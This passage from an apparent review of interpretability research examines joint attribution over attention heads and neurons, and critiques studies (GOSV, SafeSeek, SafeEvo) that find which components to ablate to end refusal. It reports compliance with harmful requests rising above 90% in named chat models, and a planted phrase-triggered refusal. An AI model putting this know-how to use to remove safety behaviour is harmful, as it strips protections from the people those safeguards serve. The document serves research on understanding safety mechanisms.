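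Soft gates avoid sampling. A gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 multiplies each head's output, and the loss changes smoothly with the gate, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every gate. This takes much less compute than sampling, but the optimisation may leave some gates near 0.5, and the effect of halving a head's output doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it.

Hard gates with a straight-through gradient combine features of both. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe a version for edges, which a method called DiscoGP uses. Each edge has a number $\ell$, and the method computes a random score

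$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and a small $\tau$ keeps most scores close to 0 or 1. Rounding $s$ gives a hard gate, which keeps the edge with probability $\sigma(\ell)$. The rounded value has no useful slope, so the backward pass ignores the rounding and uses the slope of $s$. The model therefore always runs with real on-or-off gates, but the gradient is only an approximation.

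### From pruning to attribution

Learned masks over heads began as a way to make models smaller. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, still used a local method, removing the 96 encoder self-attention heads of an English–French translation model one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. They then ranked all the heads by a gradient-based score and removed them cumulatively. Quality held until about 20% of the heads were gone and then fell sharply. In a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the limit was about 40%.

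Most heads were therefore individually dispensable, but they could not all be removed together. Redundancy could explain this, but so could the sum of many effects that are each too small to be significant alone. Michel and colleagues did not search over combinations of heads because they considered it impractical.

In the same year, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained gates for all heads together. They drew each gate from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1, and minimised

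$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \left(1 - P(g_h = 0)\right)$$

where the sum is the expected number of open gates. In an English–Russian model, they closed 38 of the 48 encoder gates and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The last heads to go were those with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

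However, Voita and colleagues continued to train the encoder while the gates closed, and some of the remaining heads took over functions from the pruned ones. Their result therefore shows how few heads a retrained model needs. To identify which heads the original model relied on, an attribution method has to keep the weights fixed.

Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, searched jointly over the 512 heads of an image model without changing its weights. The model normally takes an example of a task, such as separating an object from its background, and then applies the task to a new picture. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many examples of a task, then looked for a set of heads where inserting these averages would make the model perform the task without an example. Since 512 heads have $2^{512}$ subsets, they sampled masks that each selected a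 subset, and trained the sampling probabilities with REINFORCE. Each search took 600 updates of 320 model runs each, or 192,000 runs.

They compared the joint search with scoring one intervention at a time and with a greedy random search.

| Method | Segmentation (higher is better) | Brightening error | Colouring error | Error in filling gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, given an example | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
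| One intervention at a time | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Greedy search | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| Joint search | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |

The joint search did best on all four tasks, but greedy search came much closer to it than individual scoring did. This supports joint optimisation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because individual scoring always selected the top quarter of the candidates and greedy search first narrowed down the layers using a separate score.

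The unit of intervention mattered more than the choice between greedy and joint search. The results above come from intervening on a head at particular groups of tokens. When the joint search had to replace a head's output at every token, the brightening error rose to 0.942, worse than the greedy result.

In a small additional test on Llama-2-7B, the joint search reached 86% accuracy at naming the country a landmark is in, compared with 69% for individual scoring. The 69% came from another team's paper, so other differences in method may explain part of the gap. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2024) later adapted the same kind of search to choose heads in models that process both images and text.

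### Why a joint search can detect redundant heads

To see what the gradient measures, let $V(p)$ be the expected drop in refusal when the search ablates heads independently with probabilities $p$. The derivative for head A is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial p_A} = \mathbb{E}_S\left[v(S \cup \{A\}) - v(S)\right]$$

where $S$ is a random set of other ablated heads. The gradient is therefore A's average effect over random states of the other heads. Single-head scoring measures the same difference, but only with $S$ empty.

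In the earlier example with redundant heads A and B and independent heads C and D, the expected drop is

$$V = 0.85\, p_A p_B + 0.10\, p_C + 0.05\, p_D, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial p_A} = 0.85\, p_B$$

If the search ablates B half the time, A's gradient is 0.425, more than four times C's. In the intact model, A's gradient is zero. A joint search can detect the pair because it tests A in models that lack B.

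### How a joint search can miss them

The same formula implies that a joint search can miss redundant heads. The examples below use the invented numbers above and are not experimental results.

A's gradient is smaller than C's when B's ablation probability is below about 0.12. The sparsity penalty makes this worse, because A's probability rises only if $0.85\,p_B$ exceeds $\lambda$. The table shows where an exact gradient search would end if all four heads started with the same probability.

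| Starting probability | Penalty λ | Heads ablated at the end | Best set for this penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | A, B | A, B |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | None | A, B |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | C | A, B, C |

In the second row, ablating both A and B would improve the objective by 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. The search still moves away from ablating them, because ablating either head gains less than its penalty until the other is ablated often enough. Noise in sampled gradients might push a real search past that threshold, but only by chance.

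Larger redundant groups are harder to find. If any one of $k$ heads is sufficient on its own and each has ablation probability $p$, each head's gradient is $0.85\,p^{k-1}$. For five heads at a probability of 0.5, this is only 0.05.

Starting with high probabilities may be impractical in a large model, since ablating half its heads could leave it incoherent. In Llama-2-7b-chat, a probability of 0.01 would ablate only about ten heads at a time, but A's gradient would then be 0.0085. The low probabilities that keep the model working therefore also make redundancy hardest to detect. Hojel and colleagues started with probabilities of about 0.27, but their interventions inserted useful information about the task instead of removing the heads' contributions.

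Soft gates can have the same problem. In the toy OR gate described earlier, slightly closing both heads' gates doesn't change the result until the sum of their outputs falls from 2 to below 1. A search that starts with both gates open therefore gets a gradient of zero from the task. If a penalty then closes the gates, it can leave either head at full strength or both at half strength, and these settings are equally good.

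### Causal head gating

The most detailed study of joint attribution on ordinary language tasks is by Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*. They fit one soft gate per head while keeping the model's weights fixed. The loss is the model's error in predicting the target text, plus a term that moves the gates up or down:

$$L(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

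Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the target text, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, which is clipped so that prediction error remains the dominant term. A positive $\lambda$ favours open gates and a negative one favours closed gates.

A single fit would be hard to interpret. If a head has no effect on the task, the prediction error doesn't push its gate in either direction, so the gate might be open simply because nothing closed it. Nam and colleagues therefore start with a fit at $\lambda = 0$ and continue from there in two directions. One fit uses a positive $\lambda$ and gives the gates $G^+$, and the other uses a negative $\lambda$ and gives $G^-$. A comparison of the two assigns each head a score for three roles:

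- A facilitating head helps with the task, so its gate stays open even when the penalty pushes it to close. Its score is $G^-$.
- An interfering head harms performance, so its gate stays closed even when the penalty pushes it to open. Its score is $1 - G^+$.
- An irrelevant head has a gate that follows the penalty in both directions. Its score is $G^+(1 - G^-)$.

For instance, a head with $G^+ = 0.97$ and $G^- = 0.04$ scores 0.04 for facilitation, 0.03 for interference and 0.93 for irrelevance.

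Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three tasks: mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions. They fitted the gates with ten random seeds for each model and task. A fit takes minutes because the method has only one adjustable number per head.

To validate the scores, the researchers ranked the heads for each role and went down each ranking, comparing the probability of the target text with the gates set to 1 and to 0. As predicted, ablating facilitating heads lowered this probability, ablating irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and ablating interfering heads raised it. This supports a causal interpretation, but the test confirms the roles only in a partly gated model, with the other gates set to $G^+$. A head may have a different effect in the intact model.

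The researchers also compared the scores from causal head gating, the joint method, with a local restoration test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Heads that restored performance when their normal outputs were inserted into a corrupted run had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. The two methods therefore agreed about the heads that the local test found, but this doesn't tell us whether the additional heads found by causal head gating also matter. The comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head could facilitate in one fit and be irrelevant in another.

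Another experiment by Nam and colleagues is closer to the search for refusal heads, because they tried to remove one behaviour and keep another. They trained a mask to stop the model from learning a word task from examples in the prompt while preserving its ability to follow a written instruction for the same task, and also did the reverse. They trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth. Masks trained to remove learning from examples reduced accuracy on the sixth task to zero when the prompt contained only examples.

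The other ability survived less reliably. With the singular–plural task held out, removing instruction-following lowered accuracy from 98% to 0% on instructions and only from 98% to 92% on examples. Removing example-following lowered accuracy to 0% on examples but also to 21% on instructions. A joint mask can thus partly separate two behaviours, but the tasks may share some heads.

### Different heads with different seeds

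The same head often had different roles across the ten seeds. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a head counted as facilitating or interfering if it scored at least 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every seed | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Commonsense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
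| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

Across all models and tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one seed. Two runs of the syntax search would produce largely different lists of heads.

For syntax, about 25.6% of heads were facilitating on average across the models. If every seed chose the same heads, both facilitation columns would be about 25.6%. If every seed chose heads at random, then by a rough calculation almost no head would appear every time and about 95% would appear at least once. The actual figures are between these extremes. For mathematics, where the average was 52.6%, random choice would put only 0.2% of heads in every seed, far below the observed 25.3%. The method therefore consistently finds a substantial core of heads for mathematics.

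Nam and colleagues interpret the variation as evidence that the model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Such redundancy would produce this pattern. Suppose either of two heads can do a job alone, and each fit keeps one of them at random. A given head then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in all ten fits, but a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once. In each fit, the omitted head would count as irrelevant, which is correct as long as the other head is kept.

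Alternatively, the method may be unstable. Fits with different seeds could end at different settings for reasons unrelated to the model's mechanism, especially for heads with very small effects. The syntax results give some reason to suspect this. Since 68.5% of heads were facilitating at least once and 59.2% were interfering at least once, at least 27.7% must have been both. Nam and colleagues report that the two gates rarely diverge in a way that would give a head both roles in one fit, so most of these heads must have changed role between seeds. Simple redundancy can't explain these changes, because it can make a head unnecessary but not harmful. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head can help or interfere depending on which others are active. This may be right, but unstable fits would produce the same reversals.

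A direct test would compare how well the masks from different seeds perform and check whether a head's role in one fit predicts its effect under the other masks. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that roles vary between runs and advise fitting the gates several times.

### Is there a single correct circuit?

Exhaustive search can show whether a problem has several answers, because the search itself adds no variation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested every possible circuit in small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In this network, 85 different circuits reproduced the function perfectly, and each had hundreds of consistent interpretations as logic gates.

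This shows that many circuits can meet a common criterion for a good circuit, reproducing the model's behaviour, even if the search makes no errors. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, requiring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network but fell as the network learned more functions at once, up to about four. It is unclear how these opposite trends combine in a language model, which is far larger and performs far more tasks. The researchers note that uniqueness may not matter if the purpose is to predict or control behaviour.

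Chen, Jin and colleagues found similar variety in GPT-2. They ran DiscoGP 20 times on the Mary and John task with different random starting values. The resulting circuits had about 987 edges each and chose the right name in 99.95% of cases on average. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all 20 circuits. When the researchers added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits, the number of edges shared by all circuits fell to 11 and accuracy remained above 99%.

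They argue that this isn't instability, because every run produced a good circuit. But the amount of overlap also depended on the objective. With EdgePruning, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges when the loss concerned only the task, and 34.0% when the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Part of the variety therefore comes from the accuracy test being easy to pass. A circuit only has to prefer the correct name to the other one, which many circuits may be able to do.

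Twenty randomly chosen circuits of this size would almost never all share even one edge, but Chen, Jin and colleagues found a common core of 11 edges that achieved more than 90% accuracy alone. Three of these edges achieved 86.7%. However, when they treated the task's two sentence patterns separately, they could find other sparse circuits without those three edges.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits also compute different things. They used the greedy method ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and they varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Three extractions per condition produced 75 circuits.

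The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found for only one frequency band also helped with the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Swapping activations between bands gave no reliable sign of separate mechanisms either. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the same procedure detected the difference.

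Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery methods sample from a family of interchangeable circuits. On this view, both explanations for the seed results are partly right, because the model has enough redundancy for many sets of components to work, and minor details of the search determine which set it returns. Differences between runs are then weak evidence about whether the model has several mechanisms. The researchers recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that most runs select. That should help identify stable components, but it could exclude both members of a redundant pair if each appears in only half the runs.

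Some variation may also come from the data. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging attribution scores over many examples can combine several mechanisms into one circuit, so it groups examples before looking for circuits. Averaging over a set of harmful requests could also combine mechanisms, if the model uses different heads to refuse requests about weapons and fraud.

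### What "global" does not mean

The methods above are called "global optimisation" because they consider all heads at once. They do not guarantee finding the best possible set of heads, which is what a global optimum means in mathematics. They follow a gradient, which can lead to a poor solution, as in the four-head example. A greedy search will sometimes find a better set, and only a comparison under the same conditions can show which set is better.

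A joint search also doesn't measure interactions between heads, even though they influence its result. It outputs one number per head, either a probability or a gate. Like a Shapley value, this number doesn't show whether the chosen heads are redundant or independent. To find out, a researcher has to ablate them separately and in every combination, which takes seven tests for a group of three heads but more than a million for a group of 20.

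Chained heads show another limit. For P and Q in the earlier example, the expected drop and P's gradient are

$$V = 0.6\left[1 - (1-p_P)(1-p_Q)\right], \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial p_P} = 0.6\,(1 - p_Q)$$

As Q's ablation probability approaches 1, P's gradient approaches zero, and any sparsity penalty then removes P from the mask. Like greedy selection, a joint search can therefore leave out half of a chain, and which half depends on the starting values and noise.

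## What joint optimisation has found about refusal

Two preprints from 2026 apply joint optimisation to refusal. In January, Chu and colleagues presented GOSV (Global Optimization for Safety Vector Extraction), which searches over attention heads. In March, Yu and colleagues presented SafeSeek, which can search over heads, neurons or both and penalises large sets. Both groups found components whose removal makes a model comply with nearly all harmful requests. But Chu and colleagues attribute refusal to about 30% of a model's heads, while Yu and colleagues attribute it to about 3% of heads plus some neurons. Neither group measured whether the selected heads interact.

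### How GOSV ranks heads

GOSV adapts the REINFORCE search that Hojel and colleagues used on an image model. The search learns a selection probability for each head. A chat model answers harmful requests under each sampled mask, and the loss falls as its replies get closer in meaning to compliant ones. The objective has no sparsity penalty.

Chu and colleagues ran the search with two interventions, zero ablation and what they call harmful patching, which replaces a head's output with its average over harmful prompts. Both act only at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one.

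The researchers studied four models. Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 have 1,024 heads each, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 784. After each search, the researchers ranked the heads by their final probabilities and intervened on progressively more of them, starting from the top. In most of the models, intervening on about 1% of the heads, or roughly ten, was enough to raise the harmful-compliance rate to 50% or more. The rate rose more gradually in Qwen. It levelled off once the researchers had intervened on about 30% of the heads, which is about 235 in Qwen and 307 in each of the other models.

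Zeroing more than 30% of the heads slightly reduced compliance in some models as the text became incoherent. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, stayed stable until about 30% of the heads were zeroed and then rose sharply. In response to one request, Llama-3.1 with 160 heads zeroed refused but then gave some of the harmful content. With 320 heads zeroed it complied fully, and with 640 its reply no longer made sense.

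The loss of refusal is well supported. The judge does not count nonsense as compliance. The search used 100 of the 520 AdvBench requests later used for testing, but the interventions worked about as well on 313 requests from another set, StrongREJECT. It is harder to tell from the selected heads how refusal works.

### What the 30% figure measures

Chu and colleagues conclude that roughly a third of a model's heads encode safety, and they suggest that this is a universal characteristic of aligned models. They base this on how many of the top-ranked heads they had to intervene on before compliance stopped rising, but that number can be much larger than the number of heads that matter. Suppose refusal depends on 20 heads, and the search ranks 15 of them at the top but scatters the other five among the next 290. Compliance may then keep rising until the intervention covers about 305 heads, although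 285 of them are irrelevant.

GOSV's objective has no sparsity penalty, so nothing in it pushes an irrelevant head's probability down. One could look for such heads by restoring parts of the selected set and checking whether refusal returns, but the researchers report no test of this kind. The agreement between four models is also weak evidence for a universal figure, since all four are similar in size and the same method produced all the rankings.

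The shape of the curve also does not show that heads work together. Suppose the refusal margin, which measures how strongly the model favours refusing over answering, is spread evenly from 1 to 9 across a set of requests. Ten heads each contribute 0.5 to the margin on every request, another 300 contribute 0.014 each, and these contributions simply add up. The model complies with a request once the margin falls below zero.

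| Heads ablated | Share of 1,024 heads | Margin removed | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1% | 5.0 | 50% |
| 160 | 16% | 7.1 | 76% |
| 310 | 30% | 9.2 | 100% |

These invented heads do not interact, yet they reproduce both of GOSV's main figures. Ranking them by their separate effects on the margin would find the same 310 heads as a joint search. To show that a joint search is necessary, one would have to compare its heads with the top 30% by single-head score, using the same intervention. Chu and colleagues do not report this comparison, nor do they compare the joint effect of any group of heads with the sum of those heads' separate effects.

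The 1% result suggests, if anything, that much of the effect is concentrated in a few heads. Zhou and colleagues had already raised average compliance in Llama-2-7b-chat above one half by flattening one head per request. Neither study therefore suggests that breaking refusal on half of all requests requires a large group of heads.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) applies a simple interaction test to MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. It identifies 50 neurons connected with refusal, of which 22 promote refusing and 28 suppress complying. Ablating each group separately lowered the model's preference for refusing, and the reduction from ablating both together was within 12.6% of the sum of the two. *Perturbation Probing* takes this to confirm that effects add up neuron by neuron, but comparing two groups can't detect interactions inside either group. The neurons may also have little to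 do with the decision to refuse, because ablating them changed the format of the reply to 80% of 520 harmful requests but produced almost no harmful compliance.

### Random values and random heads

Disturbing any 300 heads might weaken refusal, so the selected heads need to be compared with 300 chosen at random. Chu and colleagues' "random patching" control randomises the inserted values, not the choice of heads. It raised compliance only slightly, as did inserting average outputs from harmless prompts. Disturbing many heads arbitrarily is therefore not enough to end refusal, but zero-ablating other heads might have worked just as well as zero-ablating the selected ones.

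The result for harmless prompts is also puzzling. If the selected heads pass the rest of the model a signal that a request is harmful, replacing their outputs with averages from harmless prompts should remove that signal. Perhaps the search chose heads that suited the main interventions, and the control values would have required different heads. The paper reports no separate searches for the control conditions.

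A control using randomly chosen heads is easy to include, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* has one for its top five heads.

### Two interventions, two lists of heads

Zero ablation and harmful patching selected largely different heads in all four models. Heads with a high probability under one intervention usually had a low probability under the other. Chu and colleagues infer that aligned models have two separate safety pathways, and that disturbing either one is enough to end refusal.

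An overlap is low only relative to a baseline. Two random sets of 307 heads out of 1,024 would share about 92 heads, or 30% of each set. Another baseline is the overlap between two runs of the same search with different random seeds. If zero ablation selected very different heads in each run, a difference between the two interventions would be poor evidence of two pathways. Nam and colleagues found that the roles of many heads changed between seeds in their joint search. Chu and colleagues averaged their compliance rates over three runs with different seeds but do not report how much the selected heads varied.

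Different interventions can also pick out different parts of one mechanism. If a head adds 1.0 to the refusal margin on every harmful request, zeroing it removes that contribution, but replacing its output with its average over harmful prompts changes nothing, because the output already equals that average. If another head is inactive while the model writes its reply, zeroing it during the reply has no effect, but inserting an average recorded at the end of a prompt adds a signal that is normally absent. Zhou and colleagues' single-head rankings also differed greatly between ablations, so low overlap is not unique to joint searches.

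The claim that either set is enough to end refusal counts against two parallel pathways. If each pathway could produce refusals without the other, ablating one would leave the other working, as with the redundant heads A and B. Ablating either set would end refusal if refusal needs both, as with the chained heads P and Q, or if each set contributes so much that losing it takes the margin below the threshold. The results would fit a single pathway with several stages, or two pathways if harmful patching does more than disable one of them, for instance by adding a signal in favour of complying. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities.

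### The comparison with Ships

Chu and colleagues argue that global optimisation identifies safety heads more accurately, citing a comparison with Ships, the single-head score of Zhou and colleagues. The table gives harmful-compliance rates in per cent.

| Model | Requests | Unmodified model | Ships | GOSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | AdvBench | 0.4 | 33.1 | 92.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | StrongREJECT | 0.3 | 33.9 | 91.1 |
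| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 1.0 | 15.2 | 96.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StrongREJECT | 1.6 | 16.6 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 1.7 | 0.0 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongREJECT | 7.7 | 0.6 | 90.4 |
| Mistral-7B | AdvBench | 35.6 | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | StrongREJECT | 29.7 | 8.3 | 99.4 |

The GOSV rates appear to come from whichever of the two interventions worked better on each model, since nearly all of them match a table that reports results this way. The exception is Llama-3.1 on StrongREJECT, where the other table gives 92.0%. Neither issue could account for the size of the gap between GOSV and Ships. GOSV as a whole ended refusal far more effectively than Ships in this test, but the two methods differ in much more than how they search.

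| | Ships, as Zhou and colleagues used it | GOSV |
|---|---|---|
| Search | One head at a time | All heads at once |
| Objective | A large change in probabilities or activations, in any direction | Replies that resemble compliance |
| Intervention | Flattened attention or scaled-down output | Zero or average output |
| Tokens affected | All | The last one |
| Number of heads | One to five | Up to about 30% of all heads |

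Only the first difference concerns the dispute over local and global attribution. The last, the number of heads, may be the most important. Chu and colleagues do not say how many heads they selected with Ships, but they report using official configurations and default values for their baselines. If they followed Zhou and colleagues' practice, they compared a handful of heads selected by Ships with around 300 selected by GOSV. The number makes a large difference in GOSV's own results, where compliance rises from about half of requests at 1% of the heads to nearly all at 30%.

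The objective also matters, because GOSV optimises for almost the same thing that the judge then measures, whereas a head can get a high Ships score merely because removing it damages the model. This seems to have happened with Mistral, whose compliance on AdvBench fell from 35.6% to 0.4% with Ships. Chu and colleagues note that the interventions selected using Ships impaired normal functioning in both Mistral and Qwen, so the low rates probably reflect broken replies rather than firmer refusals.

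A local method could avoid this problem by scoring heads specifically for lost refusal. Yu and colleagues, including Zhou, describe Ships as the average fall in the probability of refusing, with any rise counted as zero. This differs from the original study's unsigned score and would be a stronger competitor. Greedy selection might be stronger still, as it was in Hojel and colleagues' experiments on images.

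### Heads, neurons or both

SafeSeek addresses one of GOSV's weaknesses by penalising the number of selected components. It gives each component a hard on-or-off gate and trains two masks at once. One mask keeps a small circuit that should refuse harmful requests, while the other keeps most of the model, which should comply with them. A further penalty discourages overlap between the masks. Yu and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

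In Qwen3-8B, removing the selected heads and neurons raised harmful compliance from 0.3% to 99.2%. For Llama-3.1, the researchers also ran the search with heads only and with neurons only. They tested compliance on requests from the collection they used for training and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on school mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

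| Components searched | Heads removed | Neurons removed | Compliance, familiar collection | Compliance, AgentHarm | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.8% | 7.9% | – | – |
| Heads | 8.89% | – | 60.2% | 60.0% | −5.0 | −10.4 |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% | 81.5% | −2.9 | −5.5 |
| Neurons | – | 0.32% | 96.1% | 96.6% | −5.2 | −5.5 |

Removing 91 whole heads reduced refusal less than removing a small fraction of the neurons did, and it lowered MMLU performance more. Whole heads therefore look like a poor unit for describing refusal in this model. A head usually does several things, so removing all of it also removes functions unrelated to refusal.

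However, the last row doesn't necessarily show that MLP neurons alone are enough. Yu and colleagues define a neuron as any single output of a weight matrix, including the matrices inside attention heads. According to their appendix, the neuron-level search for refusal covered both attention and MLP modules. The comparison may therefore be between whole heads and smaller units, some of which are parts of heads.

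Heads could still matter to refusal even if a joint search found only MLP neurons. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that an MLP neuron works on one token position at a time and cannot compare tokens. It argues that such neurons can only transform and stabilise safety signals already in the residual stream. If heads collect the information that shows a request is harmful, and neurons turn it into a refusal, then refusal depends on both steps, and a search with a sparsity penalty will tend to remove only the one whose removal incurs the smaller penalty.

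Yu and colleagues penalised heads more heavily than neurons when they searched over both together. The 3.03% figure partly reflects this choice, and a different balance of penalties would probably have given a different mixture of heads and neurons.

In another of the study's experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3.1 to refuse any request that contained a certain phrase. Removing 3.61% of the heads reduced these refusals from 100% to 6.6%, while removing 0.42% of the neurons reduced them to zero. Whole heads thus accounted for most of this phrase-triggered refusal, but only about 60% of the loss of ordinary refusal. Ordinary refusal may rely more on what happens after the heads have collected the information, though one planted behaviour is weak evidence for this.

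The results also depend heavily on how the gates work. When Yu and colleagues trained the combined search without the straight-through gradient, the selected components raised compliance to only 21.1%, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 28.6 points. Searching over all components together was therefore not enough to find a useful set. The researchers do not report results for a greedy search or a single-head ranking on the same task, so their study doesn't test whether joint optimisation is better than local attribution.

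### Why the number of heads differs tenfold

GOSV's 30% and SafeSeek's 3% both apply to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the two results appear to disagree sharply. A third study of the same model, *First Token Matters* (2026), selects 200 heads. It adds up gradient-based scores for each head's outgoing connections and takes the heads with the highest totals.

| Study | Heads in Llama-3.1-8B | Share of heads | What determined the number |
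|---|---|---|---|
| GOSV | About 307 | About 30% | The point where compliance stopped rising |
| *First Token Matters* | 200 | 19.5% | A fixed choice by the researchers |
| SafeSeek, heads only | 91 | 8.89% | A sparsity penalty |
| SafeSeek, heads and neurons | 31 | 3.03% | A sparsity penalty, with neurons removed as well |

The tenfold difference is between GOSV, which searched only over heads, and a search that could also remove neurons. When both searches are limited to heads, the difference is about threefold, and the larger set also had a larger effect. GOSV reached 96.4% compliance on AdvBench, while SafeSeek's 91 heads reached 60.2% on SafeSeek's own requests.

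At a similar level of compliance, GOSV may even have needed fewer heads than SafeSeek. It reached 50% compliance in most models with only about 1% of the heads. If Llama-3.1 was one of those models, about ten heads achieved nearly as much as SafeSeek's 91, even though GOSV had no sparsity penalty. The two studies used different requests and different judges, and GOSV intervened only at the last token, while SafeSeek's gates act on a head's output at every token. It is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

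None of these numbers is the number of safety heads in the model. *First Token Matters* also selects 200 heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 25.5% of the total, which shows how freely researchers can set the size of the set. It would be more informative to plot compliance and general ability against the number of heads for each method, using the same intervention, requests and judge.

### Zero compliance from an isolated circuit

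Yu and colleagues also claim that a small circuit is sufficient for refusal, because Llama-3.1 never complied with a harmful request when reduced to the circuit from their other mask. This circuit keeps only 0.32% of the heads, or about three, and 1.38% of the neurons. Removing a different set, made up of 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons, ended refusal, so the two results do not describe one group that is both necessary and sufficient.

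Zero compliance could also mean that the circuit is broken, since a transformer with three heads left could well produce nonsense. Elsewhere in the study, Yu and colleagues attributed a low rate of a planted behaviour to model collapse. A version of their method without the straight-through gradient had reduced the behaviour to zero, but accuracy on mathematics problems had also fallen from 72.0% to zero.

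The isolated circuit was trained to produce refusals, so it may really refuse. Showing this would require counting explicit refusals and testing the circuit on harmless requests, because a circuit that always writes "I cannot" has not preserved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The corresponding circuit in Qwen3-8B kept 0.87% of the heads and 9.10% of the neurons. It complied with 2.3% of requests from the familiar collection, slightly more than the intact model's 0.3%.

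### A later study with random controls

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up, applied the same kind of search to MLP neurons only. It studied Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B before any safety training, and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Miao Yu and Kun Wang co-wrote both *SafeEvo* and *SafeSeek*, so it is not an independent replication, but it includes the random control that both earlier studies lack. For each model, the researchers ablated the selected neurons, less than 1% of the total, and then an equal number of random neurons from the same weight matrices.

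| Model | Compliance, intact | Circuit ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

In Llama and Mistral, the effect is clearly specific to the selected neurons. In Qwen, random ablation produced more than half of the increase in compliance, and the share of explicit refusals fell from 61.0% to 22.6%. Each model was tested with only one random set, so another set could give a different result. Still, the Qwen figures show that removing arbitrary components can weaken refusal considerably without making the model incoherent. GOSV's results for another version of Qwen2.5-7B and SafeSeek's for Qwen3-8B might include a similar general effect.

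Yu, Huang and colleagues also counted explicit refusals when they tested the circuits alone, which avoids SafeSeek's problem with broken replies. With attention intact and all other MLP neurons removed, the circuits refused every harmful request in a test of 50 prompts, while the intact models refused between about 16% and 48%. The circuits can therefore produce refusals, but the researchers report no test of the isolated circuits on harmless requests. The circuits might refuse everything, because training rewarded them only for refusing harmful requests.

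Repeated searches gave different circuits. At a single stage of training, the average overlap between independently extracted circuits was 0.26 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). For two circuits of equal size, about 41% of each circuit's components would also belong to the other. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of each circuit still varies from run to run.

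The researchers interpret the variation as redundancy. Ablating one circuit reduced refusals to 0.6% or less, so the redundancy can't consist of several complete circuits, each able to take over from the others. The circuits might share components that all of them need, or the search might choose somewhat arbitrarily among neurons with small effects.

Overlaps were much higher, between 0.78 and 0.98, when a circuit was followed through successive stages of safety training. But each search started from the circuit found at the previous stage, which makes similar results more likely. The independent searches are a better guide to how precisely the method can identify a circuit.

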